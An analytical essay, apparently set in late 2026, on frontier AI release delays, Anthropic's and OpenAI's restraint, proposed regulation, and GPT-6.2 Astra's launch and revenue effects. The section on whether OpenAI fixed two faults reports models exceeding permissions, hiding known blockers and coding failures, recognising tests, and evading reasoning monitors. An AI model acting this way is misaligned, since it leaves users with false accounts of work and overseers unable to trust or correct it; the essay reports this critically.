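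The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers still have the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research go *s* times as fast as the one before. In a wait of *d* days, staff using the older model do work that would have taken *d*/*s* days with the new one, so they lose *d*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If *s* is 1.5, a 14-day wait sets them back less than 5 days.

Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that the most dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away. Anthropic's rule would then delay them by 28 days in total. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay them by four to six months. That is still well short of the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

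| How much faster research goes with each new model | Time bought by six 14-day waits | Time bought by six waits of 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 28 days | 4 to 6 months |
| 3 times | 56 days | 8 to 12 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the more a new model speeds up research, the more progress a wait delays. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when recursive self-improvement is most rapid, which makes a waiting period a reasonable design for that danger. But fourteen days is very short, and Amodei himself called it a "first small step".

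### Whether Anthropic was responding to OpenAI

Anthropic is not known to have cited OpenAI's decision as a reason for any of this. Amodei mentioned OpenAI in the November essay, but Parekh reports that he did so to credit the company for a new way of measuring capability. He gave weight security, alignment, monitoring and misuse as the reasons for the delays.

Competition law gave Anthropic good reason not to mention a rival's example even if one had influenced it, so its silence does not settle the question. But the order of events also counts against reciprocity. He was calling for a slowdown before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and by the time he announced his own delays, OpenAI had a new flagship on sale and was no longer showing restraint that he could match.

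Anthropic arguably took advantage of OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra. It offered a much better free model than OpenAI's, cut the price of its flagship, widened access to Mythos and raised $81 billion, all before saying anything about a delay. On this view, Anthropic is the company in the first payoff example that collects 5 points by releasing while its rival holds back.

Anthropic would probably have done most of this even if OpenAI had released Astra. Sonnet 5.5 came out before the news broke, and Anthropic had been preparing its share sale since the summer. It cut the price of Fable by a fifth, but it had cut the price of Opus by the same proportion six days before OpenAI's decision. If Anthropic had been hurrying to exploit the gap, it would have wanted Fable 5.2 on sale in October, when OpenAI had nothing new at the top of its range.

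A more charitable reading is that Anthropic was showing restraint in its own way, by keeping the unrestricted model from the general public, paying for safety work and asking for rules that would bind everyone. Amodei has a theory of how restraint spreads, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

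If he is right, one company's caution can change what its competitors do without any agreement between them. OpenAI's decision may have influenced Anthropic in this way, because a company that markets itself on safety would not want its main rival to get the credit for withholding a model. This is speculation, and no statement from Anthropic supports it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was not persuaded by the theory. Anthropic has to be at the front to do the most to raise other companies' standards, but staying there makes everyone else go faster. Amodei admits this tension, and also that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thought that even the "top" of Anthropic's race was woefully inadequate. If so, reaching it isn't worth speeding up the whole field.

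On balance, Anthropic failed to reciprocate OpenAI's restraint in the weeks when it would have mattered. It later held back somewhat for its own reasons. That was better than nothing, and in one respect more impressive than reciprocating, because OpenAI was competing at full strength again. But it was also easier than it would have been in October, because by then Anthropic had completed its share sale and its flagship was three weeks old.

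### Rules that would bind everyone

Anthropic's own steps could last only as long as it was willing to accept the cost. Amodei therefore spent much of the November essay on a law for companies at or near the frontier. Its five elements, as Parekh summarizes them, are:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
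- **Testing and auditing** by the government or licensed outside organizations, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators** with employee-like access, on the model of the supervisors who work inside banks.
- **A speed limit** on recursive self-improvement, in the form of a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve the next.
- **Pacing the frontier**, by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

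All five measures depend on Congress. The speed limit would slow development directly. Testing and the capability thresholds could slow development and release, but only when a model fails. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators would mostly help others see what a company is doing.

Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Johnson reported that Amodei was more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to make their models safer. A limit on computing power would apply equally to careful and careless companies, whereas a safety rule would have kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market while allowing a rival with a safer model to continue. OpenAI would then have had a stronger commercial reason to fix the model's faults early.

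He wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz, who was very critical of the rest, strongly agreed with both. The politics had also become more favorable, since Democrats had just won the House and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

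Companies and governments had meanwhile signed two voluntary agreements. One was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI), which dates from 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed its decision. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

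The accord brings in some of the companies most likely to undercut a truce between OpenAI and Anthropic. Auditors could also make it easier for each company to believe what the others say about their models. Amodei wrote that the accord called for steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But confirming that a rival has sound internal controls does not show that it is holding anything back. None of the requirements with deadlines obliges a company to delay a model, so a company can meet all of them and still gain by releasing first.

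The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Anthropic might learn sooner from such alerts that an OpenAI model had started to exceed its permissions, and could then check its own models for the same fault. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so the Call gives neither company reason to expect the other to wait. Google and Meta did not sign, and Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on 10 November.

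## GPT-6.2 Astra and the cost of the delay to OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both became available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day. Paying customers had to wait for GPT-6 Astra while selected organizations got access first, but this time they did not have to wait.

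GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra and the same as Fable 5.2. The price of cached input fell by 60%, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens, which helps customers whose agents repeatedly read the same files. GPT-6.2 Sol cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra scored

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own comparisons, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and by 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. It cost less than a third as much on both. It also passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Fable 5.2 for about a sixth of the cost. In tests by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, GPT-6.2 Astra completed over three times as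 many tasks as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. The comparison favors OpenAI because Fable's results exclude nine tasks that triggered a fallback model, and its cost was measured at maximum effort, which few customers would use for ordinary work.

Independent results were closer. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index and Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). The average task cost $4 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 on Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) points out that the two tied at 62 when Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting. They were also level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and is produced by the research organization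 Epoch AI.

GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task. Three weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, had scored the same on version 5 at $6.24 per task, so customers could now get roughly the same performance for about a sixth of the cost.

The release also gave buyers a better reason to pay for Astra. GPT-6 Astra had led GPT-6.1 Sol by only 2 points on version 5 while costing five times as much per token. GPT-6.2 Astra led GPT-6.2 Sol by 5 points and cost four times as much. Programmers gained less from choosing Astra, because Sol came within half a point of it on FrontierCode 2.0.

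### What users thought of it

Many early testers were scathing. 凤凰网 reported that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after launch, and that the developer Theo Browne wrote a long post about why he hated it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and saw no clear improvement over its predecessor.

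Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, listed complaints that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, finished tasks too early and gave confusing answers. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements. That may be true of Shumer, who can't have learned much about the final version in eight minutes. But the complaints continued after everyone had the final version. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

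Testers complained that GPT-6.2 Astra stops early, a problem that GPT-6.1 Astra had reduced. OpenAI may have lost some of that improvement while making the new model more cautious, or testers may have run into a weakness left over from GPT-6 Astra.

Mowshowitz waited ten days before judging GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities. He concluded that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and he reported that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. He kept using Opus 5.5, which had come out before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. His choice suggests that, for at least one user, OpenAI's lack of a new flagship was not the only reason to prefer a competitor's model.

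The launch also got less attention than it might have in October. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as "lost" among the week's other events, which included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge.

### Whether OpenAI fixed the two faults

GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its permissions and had not always reported truthfully on its work. In GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI seems to have reduced the permission violations to the level of GPT-6 Astra, but the model still did not always report truthfully.

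Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the system card, OpenAI's safety documentation for the release. OpenAI found that both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agentic work. Staying within permissions is mainly a problem for agents, so a serious regression in that behavior should have shown up in those tests.

One outside test also suggests that the model behaves better. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs GDPx, a benchmark of professional work that includes an alignment score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6%, about four times the previous best of 9.3%, set by Fable 5.2. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Jain had complained that GPT-6.1 Astra would go ahead without asking, so this improvement is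 close to the one OpenAI needed to make.

There are two reasons to be cautious about GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is a weak baseline, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found it attacking software projects without permission in simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so its good results may partly reflect better behavior during tests. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 Astra was still pretty misaligned and commonly took on more than users had asked for.

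The system card reports that honesty got worse in the new models, which were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. For example, a model that couldn't test a bug fix because a server was down might hand over the code as finished without mentioning that the final tests hadn't been run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops work. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relayed a report by the technology site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. The comparison is probably with GPT-6 Astra. Doubling a rate of 1% would matter far less than doubling one of 20%, but programmers have good reason to check the model's work either way.

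OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave misleading reports, and seven weeks later sold another model that had also regressed in this respect. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, and it had both faults at once, which made each more dangerous. Or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard because it had gone two and a half months without a new flagship and Fable 5.2 was on sale. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra.

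The benefit of the delay depends on whether OpenAI held to its standard. If it did, customers got a model that was safer in both respects. Otherwise, the delay fixed one fault but left customers with much of the other.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also harder to supervise than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thought monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage, for now.

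### How long the gap lasted

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days after it would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. The earlier model would have come out in October, but the exact date is not known. Zeff reported that its launch had been days or weeks away, which suggests a delay closer to 47 days. The full gap between flagships was 75 days, counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but customers would have waited until October for an upgrade anyway.

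How much that matters depends on how fast the field is moving. METR reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

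| Gap before GPT-6.2 Astra | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since GPT-6 Astra | 75 days | 1.61 times |
| Since a planned release on 1 October | 47 days | 1.35 times |
| Six weeks | 42 days | 1.30 times |
| One month | 30 days | 1.21 times |
| Since a planned release on 31 October | 17 days | 1.11 times |

METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. If a company released no better model for six weeks while a rival reached 27 hours, it would be selling a model with a horizon of about 21 hours. Some customers would notice, particularly those who leave agents running overnight.

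OpenAI kept improving the base model for later versions while it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. If a share *c* of its usual progress continued during the gap, the loss is a factor of 2^((1 − *c*)*t*/3.6). For a six-week gap, the loss is a factor of 1.14 if half of the progress continued, instead of 1.30 if none did. If all of it continued, OpenAI's next model was as good as it would otherwise have been, and the company lost only the sales it could have made in the meantime.

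Progress inside OpenAI also depends on which models its staff can use. They usually get new models before the public does, and OpenAI had rolled out GPT-6 Astra internally weeks before its launch. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A company in that position can make progress quickly without releasing a new model, unless it also withholds new models from its own staff.

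The rankings similarly show that OpenAI was far behind for about a week. At the end of October, GPT-6 Astra was only 2 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, then in first place. The gap to first place widened to 7 or 8 points after Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra cut it to 3 eight days later.

Even if GPT-6.1 Astra had been good enough for first place, Fable 5.2 would probably have overtaken it on 9 November. OpenAI lost at most 39 days at the top of the index by withholding the model, and only 9 if it would otherwise have released the model on 31 October.

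### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so OpenAI was taking in a little over $4 billion a month. OpenAI disputes that growth has stalled and describes itself as "rapidly growing".

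The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. Revenue can grow that much in a year and still be flat for the last two months. "About $50 billion" is also a rounded figure, so a rise from $48 billion to $51 billion over two months could look flat, even though that pace would add more than 40% over a full year.

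In September, many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion therefore wrongly suggests that revenue fell by nearly 30%. The larger figure is the fairer one to compare with Anthropic's revenue, though, because it uses Anthropic's method.

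OpenAI's third-quarter results help to estimate how fast its revenue was growing before it confirmed the withholding. They can't show what the withholding cost, because the quarter ended two days later. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is an average annual rate of $40 billion. If the rate rose steadily to $50 billion at the end of September, it started July near $30 billion and grew by almost $7 billion a month.

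Two more months of similar growth would have raised annualized revenue to about $63 billion by the end of November. That would have brought in roughly $1.1 billion more over October and November than if annualized revenue had stayed at $50 billion. By comparison, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion.

This estimate is crude. The quarterly and annualized figures may not count the same things, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra probably gave September sales a boost that would have faded even without the withholding. The estimate is best read as a rough upper limit on the sales OpenAI lost in those two months from all causes, not just the withholding.

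Market share would be better evidence than revenue, but the best-known figures predate the delay. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that result. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, OpenAI had been losing business customers to Anthropic for two years before it withheld the model, and a further loss in autumn 2026 would partly continue that trend.

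### Other reasons OpenAI might have lost ground

At least five other things could have flattened OpenAI's revenue that autumn. They would have left different traces.

| Possible cause | When losses would begin | Where they would appear | Would GPT-6.2 Astra reverse them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | October | Difficult, valuable work done on flagship models | Mostly |
| OpenAI's price cuts | 22 September | API revenue, while token use keeps rising | No |
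| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Coding and agents, with the money going to Anthropic | Partly |
| Agent security incidents | July | Large firms that give agents access to their systems | Only if they trust it more |
| Too little computing power | Whenever demand exceeds supply | Usage limits, slow answers and high prices | Partly, because it uses fewer tokens |
| Stricter release requirements | August | Longer waits for each new model | No |

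The price cuts are the most obvious explanation for the flat revenue. OpenAI halved the price of Sol on 22 September, just before revenue stopped growing. A company that had been spending $1 million a month on GPT-5.6 Sol could then buy the same number of tokens for $500,000, so it had to double its use for OpenAI to earn as much from it. A week later, GPT-6 Astra's customers also got a much cheaper alternative, GPT-6.1 Sol. Between the two flagships, OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Terra, another cheap model. With prices falling this fast, revenue could easily stay flat while use grew rapidly. The cuts would affect subscription revenue less, because subscribers pay a monthly fee.

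The launch of Opus 5.5 was also well timed, and it would have hurt OpenAI even if GPT-6.1 Astra had not been withheld. The effects of the launch and the withholding are hard to separate, because a better Astra in October might have won back some of the developers who had switched.

The security incidents began too early to explain a change in October on their own, but they show that OpenAI was in trouble before the decision. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to recover from the embarrassing attack on Hugging Face and as having fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described it as striving to regain the initiative. Big customers were also slow to get GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI left it switched off by default for enterprises, so an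 administrator had to enable it.

A shortage of computing power fits the evidence least well. A company that can't serve all its customers doesn't usually halve its prices, and OpenAI offered its "Ultrafast" service for both GPT-6.2 models from the first day. The shortage may have been worse earlier in the autumn, which would explain why OpenAI worked so hard to make its models use fewer tokens. But OpenAI had a reason to do that even without a shortage, because cheaper models attract customers.

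If the withholding had been the main cause, revenue should have weakened most in the second half of October and picked up after 17 November. Reported revenue was instead flat throughout the period, including the new flagship's first two weeks. That pattern fits the price cuts somewhat better, but it is only weak evidence against the withholding as the main cause, because two weeks is too short for large customers to switch back. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many tokens customers bought from each model each week, but its rivals would also learn a good deal from the data.

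On this evidence the withholding probably cost OpenAI some hundreds of millions of dollars in sales at most, and quite possibly much less.

### Stricter requirements for later models

The withholding was one of several delays that OpenAI imposed on itself in 2026. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra, possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the company published guidelines for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The documentation would be based on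 the safety case, the detailed argument that a nuclear or aviation company makes to show that its system is safe enough. OpenAI called safety cases of that quality an aspiration.

On 16 November, a day before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site inside the company. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes and for what the assessors may publish, which a rival would want to know before trusting their findings.

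OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It sets out precautions for three stages in a model's life:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
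- **Internal deployment.** OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff use it widely, then monitors it closely.
- **External deployment.** OpenAI guards against both misuse by customers and misbehavior by the model across a very large number of users.

OpenAI said in the same document that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The August pause and the lack of an October flagship make this claim believable, although a company has some reason to make it even when the effect is small, because it sounds responsible and excuses a late product.

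The long-term effect on OpenAI depends on where in the process the extra time falls. Suppose the new requirements add two weeks to each model. If OpenAI spends those weeks on final tests while another team trains the next model, each release is two weeks late, but the delay does not grow. At METR's rate of progress, that is a lasting disadvantage of about 9% in time horizon. If the two weeks instead come before each training run and nobody can start the next model sooner, the delays add up. After five generations, OpenAI would be ten weeks behind where it would have been, and its time horizon would be lower by a factor of more than 1.5.

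Final tests before sale delay only a model's release, but safety documentation that a team must finish before it can continue training delays the training itself, unless the team can write it while the previous run is still going. The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September could therefore set the company back more than its decision that day to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.
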